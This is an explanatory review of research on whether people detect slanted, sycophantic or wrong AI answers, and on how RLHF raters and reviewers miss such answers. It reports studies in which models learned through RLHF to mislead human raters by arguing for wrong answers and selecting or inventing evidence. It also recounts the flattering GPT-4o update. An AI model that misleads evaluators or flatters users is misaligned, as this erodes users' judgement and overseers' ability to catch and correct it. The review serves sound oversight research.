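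Readers who catch individual falsehoods may also fail to conclude that the assistant is unreliable. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), false claims persuaded people less than true ones. Yet people who had talked to the unhelpful assistant trusted it just as much in the final round as others trusted the helpful one, unless the researchers had told them which claims were false. DISARM's running summary, which adds up suspicious replies across a conversation, could provide such feedback, but only if the tool's judgments were accurate.

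## Whether expertise helps

Explanations help most when a reader can check them, so readers with more expertise ought to have an advantage. That expertise may be in the subject, in how AI systems work, or in reading AI-written text, and a reader can have one kind without the others. A cardiologist, for example, may know little about language models. Any of the three could help a reader notice slant or resist it, but doing one doesn't guarantee doing the other.

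### Professionals given wrong advice

Most of the evidence on subject knowledge comes from medicine and concerns advice that is wrong rather than slanted. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan in 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT as well as their usual reference sources. Half the physicians got recommendations without errors, while the other half got recommendations in which the researchers had planted errors for three of the six cases.

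Physicians offered sound ChatGPT recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, while those offered recommendations of which half contained errors scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The drop on the cases with errors was probably about twice as large, since the second group's other recommendations were sound. Some physicians never saw the errors, because only about 70% consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

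Medical knowledge and 20 hours of AI training together did not fully protect these physicians. The trial can't show whether either helped, because every participant had both.

Studies that compare more and less experienced professionals suggest that subject knowledge helps against errors. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms. The radiologists believed a new AI product was suggesting the ratings, but the researchers had made the suggestions up. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

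| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the AI's suggestion was wrong, more experienced radiologists read mammograms much more accurately than less experienced ones, but even the most experienced got more than half of those mammograms wrong. Experience made almost no difference when the suggestion was right. Another review, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, also reports that junior trainees and non-specialists agree with incorrect AI output more often than others do.

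Specialists may also gain less from good advice. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, a language model's lists of possible diagnoses made less experienced physicians more accurate but did not improve specialists' results. The specialists may have already known the answers or given the model's suggestions little weight.

### Errors and omissions

An expert who checks each statement in a slanted answer may find nothing to correct, because the answer can be accurate in every detail. This makes slant harder for an expert to catch than an error such as a wrong diagnosis, which conflicts with something a good doctor knows.

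Subject knowledge could still help by supplying what the answer left out. A travel agent who knew both hotels in the earlier example would not have to look up the missing prices. But the agent would have to remember to consider price while reading an answer about walking distances and small rooms.

Requarth (2026), in *Why expertise won't protect you from AI's influence*, argues that experts are vulnerable to AI changing which problems they focus on. A neuroscientist can tell when an AI's comment on a grant proposal gets the science wrong. But the comment also draws attention to one problem rather than another, and may do so even if the neuroscientist rejects the proposed solution. Noticing that one's view of the whole problem has shifted is a different skill from spotting a bad suggestion, and Requarth doubts that it comes with expertise.

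Requarth's best evidence on whether expertise helps doesn't involve AI. Researchers showed estate agents and undergraduates property listings with manipulated prices. The agents had seven to nine years of experience on average, yet the listed price swayed their valuations as much as the students'. The students admitted that the price had influenced them, while the agents mostly denied it and credited the property's features and their own judgement. The agents were apparently worse at noticing the influence, although some may have noticed it and been reluctant to say so.

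An assistant's answer gives an expert much more to examine than an asking price, which is a single number. None of these experiments gave professionals accurate but slanted answers about their own field and asked whether they noticed the slant. According to Requarth, nobody has yet followed scientists who use AI in their own field to see whether their thinking shifts without their knowledge. Whether specialists notice slant better than other people is therefore unknown.

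### Partisan chatbots and knowledge of AI

Knowledge of AI might help in a different way, by making people expect slant. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) tested politically slanted chatbots on 150 Republicans and 149 Democrats in the United States, and asked the participants how much they knew about AI.

The researchers randomly assigned each person a liberal, conservative or neutral chatbot, all based on GPT-3.5. A hidden instruction before every message told the conservative one to respond "as a radical right US Republican" without using words such as "conservative". The liberal one had a matching instruction. The neutral one was told to respond as a neutral US citizen, rather than being left unmodified.

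Everyone did two tasks. In the first, they gave their opinion on two obscure political topics, asked the chatbot about each, and then gave their opinion again. One topic was a policy that conservatives tend to support (such as covenant marriage, which restricts the grounds for divorce), and the other was one that liberals tend to support (such as zoning for apartment buildings). In the second task, they played a mayor dividing spare money between education, welfare, public safety and services for veterans, and could revise their budget after discussing it with the chatbot.

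The slanted chatbots swayed people in both tasks, often against their own party's position. Democrats who used the conservative chatbot cut education's share of the budget by 5.7 percentage points and welfare's by 2.7, and gave the money to veterans and public safety. Republicans who used the liberal chatbot raised education's share by 5.0 points and welfare's by 3.4, mostly by cutting public safety. Compared with the neutral chatbot, the conservative one roughly quadrupled the odds of a larger shift to the right in both parties on topics that liberals tend to support.

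The liberal chatbot had no clear extra effect on those topics. People who used the neutral chatbot also became more liberal, so there was little room for a further shift. A little subject knowledge made no obvious difference, since the results were broadly similar among people who had no prior knowledge of the topics.

After both tasks, the researchers asked whether the chatbots had been biased. Of the people with a slanted chatbot, 54% answered "likely yes" or "definitely yes". The published participant counts imply that about 17 of the 111 people with the neutral chatbot, or 15%, gave the same answers. These rates give a d′ of about 1.1, more than twice the 0.48 for the persuading assistant in the e-book experiment. People may be more alert to bias in politics than when shopping for books. The chatbots' instructions were also extreme, and each person had heard from the chatbot on three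 subjects before answering.

### What the link with AI knowledge shows

Fisher and colleagues conclude that knowing more about AI slightly reduced the chatbots' influence, while recognising the bias did not. Their analysis doesn't properly test either claim. For opinions, the model that included AI knowledge was, in effect,

$$Y = \beta_0 + \beta_1 L + \beta_2 C + \beta_3 K + \epsilon.$$

Here Y is the change in a person's opinion, with positive numbers for a move to the right. L is 1 for people with the liberal chatbot and 0 for everyone else, and C is the same for the conservative one. K is 1 for people who said they knew more about AI than most, and ε is the remaining variation. The coefficient β₃ therefore measures whether knowledgeable people moved further left or right than others who had the same chatbot, but not whether they moved less.

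The strongest result was a β₃ of −0.79 among Democrats on the conservative topics (p = 0.01), which means that Democrats who knew more about AI moved further to the left. This would be resistance among those who used the conservative chatbot, but greater persuasion among those who used the liberal one. To test whether knowledge protects people, the model would need terms that let each chatbot's effect vary with how much people know about AI.

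It was also the only one of 12 tests of AI knowledge to reach the usual 5% threshold. If knowledge made no difference, at least one of 12 independent tests would still produce a result this strong about one time in eight.

The finding about recognising bias has the same problem. Suppose that noticing the bias halved the influence of both chatbots. People who noticed it would then end up further left than those who didn't if they used the conservative chatbot, and further right if they used the liberal one. These differences would largely cancel out, so the model could show no effect of noticing. Many people noticed the bias, but the experiment leaves open whether this made them harder to persuade.

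Even a better statistical model would not show that knowledge of AI caused any resistance, because the researchers measured this knowledge rather than assigning it. The 120 people who claimed to know more than most also differed from the rest in other ways. Among Democrats, they were about six years younger on average. Among Republicans, they were more often men and had more education. Participants also rated their knowledge after the tasks, so a frustrating or impressive conversation could have changed the rating. Fisher and colleagues acknowledge that their results on AI knowledge can only suggest hypotheses. The published tables don't show whether people who claimed more knowledge were better at noticing the bias.

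Knowing which tactics persuaders use might not have helped much in this experiment. GPT-4 labelled the budget conversations for techniques such as appeals to authority, and their use did not differ significantly between the slanted and neutral chatbots (p = 0.07). The chatbots differed more clearly in the considerations they raised. The conservative one talked about safety and the sacrifices of veterans, while the liberal one talked about fairness and vulnerable residents. Someone looking for manipulative wording could miss the slant, because each consideration is reasonable to mention.

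### Confidence without accuracy

Other evidence on AI knowledge is mixed. *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (Puppart and Aru, 2025) cites a study of clinicians by Jacobs and colleagues. Clinicians who called themselves "not at all familiar" with machine learning were seven times more likely to choose a treatment that matched an AI's recommendation than those who were "extremely familiar". This finding again relies on self-reported knowledge, and following an AI less often is an advantage only if its advice is bad.

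People who know more about AI may also be worse at judging their own performance. Requarth describes an experiment in which people used ChatGPT to answer American law school admission test questions. Those with higher AI literacy were more confident about their performance but judged it less accurately. Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse* apparently covers the same research and reports that people of all skill levels overestimated their performance. Estimating one's test score is different from noticing a shift in one's opinion, but overconfidence could make both harder.

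People who know a reason to discount what a machine says may still be influenced by it. In 1997, B.J. Fogg and Clifford Nass had people play a guessing game with a computer that praised them. As Requarth recounts, they repeatedly told some players that the praise had nothing to do with how well they were playing. These players still rated both their own performance and the computer's competence higher than players who got generic feedback did.

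### Lessons in AI literacy

Experiments that assign lessons avoid the problem of self-reported knowledge, because the researchers decide who gets taught. Puppart and Aru randomly gave 36 final-year students at Estonian high schools one of two texts. One was a general introduction to ChatGPT. The other also explained how it works, with examples of its mistakes and tips for using it, and took about four minutes to read. The students then solved eight mathematics puzzles with ChatGPT's recommendations, four of which were wrong.

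Students who had read the longer text followed 48.7% of the wrong recommendations, compared with 55.9% for students who had read only the introduction, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They also followed fewer of the right ones, 63.2% compared with 80.9%, and this difference was statistically significant. These rates give a d′ of about 0.4 for the longer text and 0.7 for the introduction. The groups are too small to show that the lesson made students worse at telling good advice from bad, but there is no sign that it made them better. The tutorial by Fan and colleagues, in which people played the role of a language model in training, also seems to have made people more resistant in general.

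A longer lesson had better results. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) gave pupils aged 13 to 15 at a French school a two-hour workshop on how language models work and fail. The pupils also practised writing prompts and evaluating answers. Two days later, they worked on six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested prompt. Half of these prompts left out important information, which tended to make the chatbot's answers vague or incomplete.

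Pupils who had attended the workshop used 51.5% of the poor prompts unchanged, compared with 66.7% for other pupils. When they did use one, they asked a follow-up question 59.2% of the time, compared with 27.9% for the others. They were also better at judging whether the chatbot's answers were correct, and their own final answers were modestly better. Their caution was specific to poor prompts, since they accepted the good ones about as often as the others did.

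However, Clerc and colleagues assigned whole classes to the workshop according to the school timetable, not at random, so the 76 pupils who took it may have differed from the 40 who did not. The workshop also did not teach pupils to recognise slant, and they explicitly left out detecting sycophancy. A pupil who sees that an answer is incomplete for a science exercise might not see that a complete-looking answer favours one side.

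Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, taught people about sycophancy. Their 60 participants, whose average age was 50, had little experience with chatbots. They ranked items by usefulness in imaginary survival situations, discussed the ranking with GPT-4o and then gave a final ranking. GPT-4o tended to repeat their mistakes. For each additional wrong item in a person's first ranking, its recommendation contained about 0.26 more wrong items.

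Halfway through, everyone watched a video that mentioned sycophancy. Some then learned general prompting techniques, while the others learned techniques for countering sycophancy, such as leaving their own assumptions out of the prompt and asking for criticism and evidence.

The special training did not make final rankings more accurate, and the assistant repeated people's wrong choices as often as before. The odds of it placing a wrong item exactly where the user had placed it did fall, by 74% relative to the group with general training (95% confidence interval 27% to 91%). The training may not explain all of this improvement, because the assistant had initially agreed more closely with the specially trained group on a related measure. Both groups had heard about sycophancy, so the experiment tested only the effect of the extra lesson.

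This kind of training is meant to improve the answer rather than the reader's ability to detect persuasion. Someone who asks for the case against their own view can get a less sycophantic answer without noticing sycophancy. But asking this way may not work on an assistant with a hidden aim, because that assistant's slant doesn't come from what the user wrote.

### Recognising AI-written text

Practice makes some people very good at recognising AI-written text. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) paid people to read non-fiction articles and decide whether a person or an AI had written each one. Half the articles came from publications such as the *New York Times*, and language models wrote the other half under the same headlines.

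In a first set of 60 articles, four people who never used language models for writing flagged 57% of the AI articles and about 52% of the human ones as AI-written, for a d′ of about 0.1. Five people who often used them for writing flagged 93% of the AI articles and 3% of the human ones, for a d′ of about 3.3. Across 300 articles, including some by a model instructed to avoid the usual signs of AI writing, the majority vote of these five was wrong once.

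Five people are a small sample, and the researchers recruited four of them because their backgrounds resembled that of the fifth, who had done very well. One of the five also failed to recognise any of the articles written to avoid detection. Still, the gap between the experienced and inexperienced readers is too large to dismiss. The inexperienced readers did not realise how badly they were doing, and rated their confidence at 4.03 out of 5, against 4.39 for the experienced readers.

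Skill at recognising AI writing probably doesn't carry over to detecting persuasion. The experienced readers mentioned vocabulary in 53% of their explanations and sentence structure in 36%. They looked for words AI often uses, such as "crucial" and "testament", lists of exactly three items and vaguely optimistic endings. These clues separate AI writing from human writing, but the same model can write a fair hotel comparison and a slanted one in the same style. People using an assistant also already know that an AI is writing, and knowing this didn't protect people in the labelling experiments.

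People also get more chances to learn an AI's style than its slant. Anyone who writes with ChatGPT knows which sentences it produced, so they learn what its writing looks like in every session, but they rarely find out which of its answers were slanted. Regular users might still learn an assistant's normal tone and notice when an answer is unusually enthusiastic about one hotel. Frequent AI users did change their beliefs less in the conspiracy experiments, but the researchers had not assigned people to use AI often, so the difference may have had another cause, and less change doesn't necessarily mean better judgement.

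Russell and colleagues did not study whether their readers could recognise slant or how they judged factual accuracy. A direct test of recognising slant would give such readers fair and slanted answers from the same model, so that they could not use authorship as a clue.

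## Human raters who judge AI answers

Most readers in these experiments were making up their own minds, so a slant they missed affected only them. AI developers collect ratings from users and pay people to judge answers, then train their models on the results. If these raters miss a slant, or like it, the model may repeat it to all its users.

### How ratings become training

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a rater typically sees two answers to the same request and picks the better one. Developers use many such choices to train a reward model, a separate AI system that gives any answer a score. In the widely used Bradley-Terry model, the chance that raters prefer answer A to answer B depends on the difference between the two scores:

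$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}.$$

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of 0.41 gives 60%. The developers then let the assistant answer many requests, score its answers with the reward model and adjust it so that high-scoring answers become more likely. They usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original model. If this training worked perfectly, the result would be

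$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y) \propto \pi_{\text{old}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta},$$

where π(y) is the probability that the model writes answer y, r(y) is the answer's score and β is the strength of the penalty.

Suppose the original model writes the slanted hotel comparison 10% of the time and the fair one 90% of the time, and β is 0.2. How training changes these percentages depends on the raters.

| Raters who prefer the slanted answer | Slanted answers after training |
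|---|---|
| 40% | 1.4% |
| 50% | 10% |
| 60% | 46% |

If raters don't notice the slant and like both answers equally, training doesn't change how often the model writes the slanted one. If they don't notice the missing prices and slightly prefer the slanted answer because it is shorter and friendlier, the model writes it nearly half the time after training. With a weaker penalty (β = 0.1), it would do so 87% of the time. Training can therefore lead a model to write an answer most of the time even when raters only slightly prefer it.

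According to *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), training makes a model more sycophantic when sycophantic answers are overrepresented among the highest-scoring answers that the original model would write. The paper also derives a correction that keeps sycophancy from rising above its original level while staying as close as possible to the usual result of training. But developers must be able to measure sycophancy to apply the correction, so someone or something still has to recognise it.

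Companies use other signals besides raters' judgments. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes combining reward signals for whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and liked by users. This combination can limit a slant in the answers if at least one signal penalizes the slant and has enough weight.

### Political slant that people can see

People can often see a slant when researchers ask them to look for one. Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies, then had 10,007 Americans compare the answers in pairs without seeing the models' names. This produced 180,126 evaluations, according to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025). Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models leaned toward Democratic views.

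Harrison (2025) reports in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* that on 18 of the 30 questions, people saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning, and Republicans saw a stronger lean than Democrats did. The perceived lean of OpenAI's models was four times that of Google's. Average ratings of Google's and DeepSeek's models were statistically indistinguishable from neutral.

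One question was whether the United States should keep the death penalty. A model from the Chinese company Alibaba answered that the country should abolish it, partly because it gives people no second chance. The answer didn't mention victims' families or deterrence, and people judged it left-leaning. They could see this from its conclusion without noticing what it left out. The slanted hotel answer is harder to judge because it never openly recommends the Alder.

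The method can also detect a slant that individuals barely see. The study's roughly 7,500 evaluations per model would be enough to reveal a slant even if people identified its direction only 52% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. The averages therefore don't show how well any one person can tell a slanted answer from a fair one. A reward model also learns from many judgements, so it could in principle pick up a slight dislike of slant that no single rater expresses reliably, but it would also pick up a slight liking for friendly wording.

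### Whether perceived slant is real

The agreement between the parties is good evidence that people were responding to something in the answers, since Democrats had little reason to exaggerate a lean toward their own side. In the first co-writing experiment, by contrast, few people objected to suggestions that supported their view. The questions were also mainly about values, so it's unlikely that people were just mistaking uncomfortable facts for bias.

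There is no independent standard for how far an answer leans. Hall accepts this in *AI's Political Architecture* and argues that on contested political questions researchers can only compare answers with one another. The comparisons can show that one answer is further left than another, but the neutral point depends on what the American respondents considered neutral, and people in another country might put it elsewhere.

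Automated tests can give different results from human ratings. In a later round of the study, covering models released by late summer 2025, people judged Grok the most left-leaning of the major models. Yet eWeek's *Anthropic: How to Spot AI Bias* reports that Grok 4 scored 96% for even-handedness in an automated test by Anthropic, just behind Gemini 2.5 Pro at 97%. These results don't necessarily conflict, because a model could handle requests from both sides equally well and still give a slanted answer to a neutral question. Hall also reports that language models' judgements of political slant often differ from people's.

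Test conditions also affect how slanted a model appears. The forum post *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias* re-examines a *Washington Post* test that counted how often ChatGPT gave only left-leaning arguments. That share fell to 62% when the post's author removed a 30-word limit on the answers, and to 34% without the test's system prompt. A model limited to 30 words may not have room for the other side's arguments, so slant in short answers may be a poor predictor of slant in long ones.

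In RLHF, raters can only reward or penalise slant they perceive, so their perception matters more than whether the slant is real. In Hall's study, Democrats, Republicans and independents all gave their highest quality ratings to answers that people had scored as unslanted, although each party liked answers favouring its own side more than the other party did. People also found answers less biased and better when the researchers had told the model to be neutral. This suggests that ratings would usually push a model away from a political slant that raters can see.

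They could also push it toward merely sounding balanced. According to Harrison, answers written under the neutral instruction more often contained words such as "balance", "complex" and "careful". A model might learn to use these words without learning to treat both sides fairly. A neutral answer can also be wrong. In February 2024, when someone asked Google's Gemini whether Elon Musk's tweets or Hitler had harmed society more, it replied that it was up to each individual to decide.

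### Confident answers and hidden errors

Raters have more trouble with mistakes they would need to check. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) found that paid raters missed factual errors that the researchers caught, especially when the answer sounded confident. The raters also thought that cautious answers contained more factual errors than ordinary ones, although the researchers' checks found fewer.

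Factual errors affected the raters' overall scores much less than refusals to answer did. Ratings of confidence and quality had a correlation of 0.68. Better answers may simply sound more confident, but if raters reward confidence itself, training on their ratings will produce more of it. Hosking and colleagues saw a hint of this in Llama 2, which was trained with RLHF and sounded more confident than the other models at the same rated quality, but it also differed from them in other ways.

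Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested the effect of training more directly by comparing the same models before and after RLHF, on questions about long passages and on programming problems. For the passage questions, they used two reward models, one built for the task and one based on general user preferences. Raters had three minutes to judge an answer about a passage and ten minutes to judge a program.

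| Task | Wrong answers approved, before and after RLHF | Mistaken judgements, before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Passages, task-specific reward | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Passages, general reward | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

The models' answers were hardly more accurate after training, but overall approval rose by 6.0, 9.4 and 14.3 percentage points.

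Approving a wrong answer adds to the raters' mistakes and approving a right one reduces them, so these figures also show which answers gained approval. If accuracy stayed constant, then for every hundred programs, raters approved about 14 more wrong ones and no more right ones. For passages with the general reward, they approved about eight more wrong answers and one more right one. With the task-specific reward, they approved about 11 more wrong answers and five fewer right ones. The raters therefore became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just more trusting, since greater trust alone would have raised their approval of right answers too.

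Raters' comments and the answers suggest why. The trained models argued more consistently for wrong answers and invented or selected more convincing evidence. Their faulty programs were harder to read and more often passed the simple tests that raters wrote. Raters put in at least as much effort as before, so carelessness doesn't explain the change. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded a model for being correct, its wrong answers misled people far less often.

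The exact figures deserve little weight today. The models were small even in 2024, and only 35 people judged the passages and ten judged the programs. In programming, the reward came from two simple software tests used as a proxy for human judgement. Raters might have done better with unlimited time, although Wen and colleagues point out that companies often collect feedback from people who spend about a minute on an answer.

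Later experiments with stronger models, including some on exam answers and on false claims in persuasive conversations, found similar weaknesses in readers. However, they didn't compare models before and after RLHF.

### Agreement that seems objective

Sycophancy poses a different problem for RLHF, because raters may reward it even when they have all the facts. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) reports that Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found in existing preference data that people were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's views.

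Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied sycophancy in personal advice. They first tested 11 leading models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. The forum had judged every poster to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster 51% of the time.

The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two, participants imagined themselves in a dispute and read a single reply. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight rounds. Some chatbots affirmed what the person had done, while others disapproved.

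People who had talked to an affirming chatbot about a real conflict rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale, and about half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. Across the experiments, people rated affirming replies 9% to 15% higher in quality. They also trusted the affirming model more, and those who had discussed a real conflict were 13% more likely to say they would return to it.

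For the real conflicts, affirming replies were rated 0.46 points higher in quality on average than disapproving ones. The margin of error suggests that the ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. If the ratings follow bell curves, a random affirming reply would be rated higher than a random disapproving one about 59% of the time. This is close to the 60% in the hotel example, where a mild preference was enough to make the slanted answer common.

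Participants often described the affirming models as "objective", "fair" or "honest", even when the models had only repeated the participants' own views. This suggests that many didn't notice the slant, but it doesn't measure how many. People who talked to a disapproving chatbot might also have called it honest, so the two groups' descriptions would need to be compared. In the live conversations, some participants may have been in the right, which would make "fair" a reasonable description.

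The experiments also had no neutral chatbot because, Cheng and colleagues explain, people often took neutral replies as quiet approval. It is therefore unclear how much of the difference in ratings came from liking affirmation and how much from disliking criticism. Both have a similar effect on training, since a model can raise its score either by flattering people or by avoiding criticism.

A rater who looks for gushing language could easily miss this kind of sycophancy. In one experiment by Cheng and colleagues, people felt more in the right when the reply took their side, but it made no significant difference whether the reply sounded warm and human or neutral and mechanical. The affirming replies were also less likely to consider the other person's point of view, and a rater who has heard only one side of a quarrel may not notice the omission.

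A model's tendency to agree with users can also affect which evidence it offers. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), people tried to find a hidden rule for sequences of numbers. Those who saw random examples that fit the rule found it 29.5% of the time, nearly five times as often as people who used an ordinary GPT chatbot. The chatbot tended to offer examples that fit the person's current guess. Such examples can be accurate and free of flattery, so a rater has little reason to mark them down.

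### How much agreement people notice

Jiang, Caliskan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond One-Way Influence*, asked people directly about sycophancy. Participants spent at least ten minutes debating a controversial question with GPT-4o, which the researchers had instructed to argue against each person's view. In some debates, the chatbot also had the person's age, occupation, opinions and other details.

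The chatbot often changed its position, mostly toward the participant's. On a five-point scale, the average shift was 1.19 points without the personal details and 1.48 points with them. Participants rated its sycophancy at 4.60 out of 9 without personalisation and 4.39 with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

People evidently couldn't tell the personalised chatbot from the standard one by how agreeable it was, but there may have been little to notice. The difference in how far the two chatbots actually moved could also be due to chance, and the sycophancy ratings have a margin of error of about 0.8 points. The experiment shows more clearly that people noticed some of the chatbot's movement. They thought the gap between their view and the standard chatbot's had narrowed by 2.3 points on a nine-point scale, or 29% of its range. The measured gap narrowed by about 1.8 points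 on a five-point scale, or 44% of its range.

The chatbot's change of position wasn't necessarily sycophantic, either. The researchers had assigned it a side, and someone who begins a debate with an extreme position may be right to concede a few points. To recognise sycophancy, a rater has to judge whether the user's arguments justified the concession.

### The GPT-4o update that users liked

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it was too sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. This was an early assessment,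 so it doesn't establish how much the ratings contributed.

Before the release, OpenAI ran automated tests, had experts talk to the model and gave the update to a small number of users. The automated tests generally looked good, and the users seemed to like the new version, judging by their thumbs-up ratings, their choices between answers and how they used the product. These measures of approval didn't record whether users thought the assistant was flattering them, so users may not have noticed the flattery, or may have noticed it and been pleased.

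Some of the expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its changed tone and style, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. OpenAI's checks before release also included no test for sycophancy. The company had to weigh the testers' vague unease against good test results and satisfied users, and it released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

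OpenAI completed the release on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday, early usage, internal signals and user feedback had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the earlier version on Monday.

OpenAI's account doesn't settle why the wider public exposed a problem that the trial users' ratings had missed, but averages can hide strong objections. If most people slightly prefer a flattering answer and a few find it alarming, the update can do well in the test and still cause an outcry when hundreds of millions of people receive it. Flattery may also become more noticeable after several conversations. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

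OpenAI responded by adding tests for sycophancy and promising to block releases when testers have serious concerns about a model's behaviour, even if user ratings are good. The promise gives more weight to people trained to judge behaviour, but they can only raise problems they notice. In this case the testers struggled to name the sycophancy even though it was conspicuous.

Recognising flattery doesn't always make people object to it, as Cheung's experiment with donation advice showed. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes ChatGPT users who found its feedback meaningless once they realised it would validate any position. Some lost motivation when they learned their confidence had rested on flattery. But others welcomed the validation and considered it good for their mental health. If enough people like them give flattering answers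 a thumbs-up, training will reward sycophancy even when users recognise it.

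## What the findings mean for human oversight

People can supervise AI by rating answers for training, approving each answer before it goes out, or auditing a large batch afterwards. For work that people can't reliably judge unaided, researchers have developed scalable oversight methods, such as having one AI criticise another's answer or having two AIs debate in front of a human judge. The reader's task differs across all these forms of oversight, and a hidden slant is easier to miss in some than in others.

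### One reader

Approval by a single reader assumes that a slanted answer looks wrong to someone who has no fair answer to compare it with. Suppose that 20 of an assistant's 1,000 answers are slanted, and that a reader flags 22% of the slanted answers and 5% of the fair ones. The 22% is roughly the share of people who reported bias in the persuading assistant in the e-book experiment. The 5% is an assumption, and probably a generous one, because 10.7% of people there reported bias in the neutral assistant. The reader's flags are then

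$$20 \times 0.22 \approx 4 \text{ true}, \qquad 980 \times 0.05 = 49 \text{ false}.$$

The reader approves about 16 of the 20 slanted answers, and only one flag in 12 is correct. Anyone who follows up on the flags will spend most of their time checking fair answers and may start to dismiss the flags.

The flags are unreliable partly because slanted answers are rare. If half of the 1,000 answers were slanted, the same reader would raise 110 true flags and 25 false ones. Asking the reader to be more suspicious doesn't solve the problem. The reader's two rates give a d′ of about 0.87. At that d′, a threshold low enough to catch half of the slanted answers in the original mix would also flag about 190 fair ones.

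Professional reviewers might do better than shoppers, since they are looking for problems. But to catch the slanted hotel answer, a reviewer would still have to look up the missing prices and do similar checks for every other answer in the batch.

### Several readers

Adding readers helps if they miss different things. Suppose three people read every answer independently, and the company investigates an answer if any of them flags it. The chance that at least one of them flags a slanted answer is

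$$1 - (1 - 0.22)^3 \approx 0.53,$$

and the same calculation for a fair answer gives 0.14. The three readers catch about 10 slanted answers but raise about 140 false flags. The company could instead investigate only when at least two readers agree, which makes the flags more reliable but misses nearly all of the slanted answers.

| Rule | Slanted answers caught, of 20 | Fair answers flagged, of 980 |
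|---|---|---|
| One reader | 4 | 49 |
| Any of three independent readers | 10 | 140 |
| At least two of three independent readers | 2 | 7 |
| Any of three readers with a shared blind spot | 5 | 140 |

The last row shows what happens if the readers miss the same things. Suppose five of the 20 slanted answers contain gushing language, which each reader catches 88% of the time, and the other 15 slant only by omission, which nobody catches. Each reader still flags 22% of the slanted answers, or 4.4 on average, but three readers together catch only about five. If their false alarms are independent, they also flag about 90 more fair answers than a single reader does.

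Readers seem likely to miss the same kinds of slant. In the interviews by Shi and colleagues, almost everyone recognised unrequested product recommendations as manipulative, but only half recognised excessive flattery as such. If an answer leaves out a price, every reader who doesn't look it up will miss it.

*SLMJury* (2026), which tested language models as judges, gives a formula for the cost of shared errors. If K judges each make an error with probability ε, and the average correlation between two judges' errors is ρ, the variance of the panel's error is proportional to

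$$\frac{\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)}{K}\,[1+(K-1)\rho].$$

A panel of K judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ is equivalent to K/[1 + (K − 1)ρ] independent judges, which equals K when ρ is zero. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 among ten AI judges, which makes the ten equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. With that correlation, a panel of any size would be equivalent to fewer than five. In the *SLMJury* tests, the best panel of three judges was right 89.61% of the time, 0.06 percentage points more than the best single judge.

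The formula applies equally to people, but the correlation may be larger or smaller for them. Most of the experiments on slant gave each person their own conversation, so they can't show how often human reviewers would miss the slant in the same answer.

Discussion doesn't necessarily help reviewers correct each other. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), people read an AI debate about a little-known scientific or technological development and chose between two statements. Some then discussed the choice in small groups for up to ten minutes, and their accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% afterwards.

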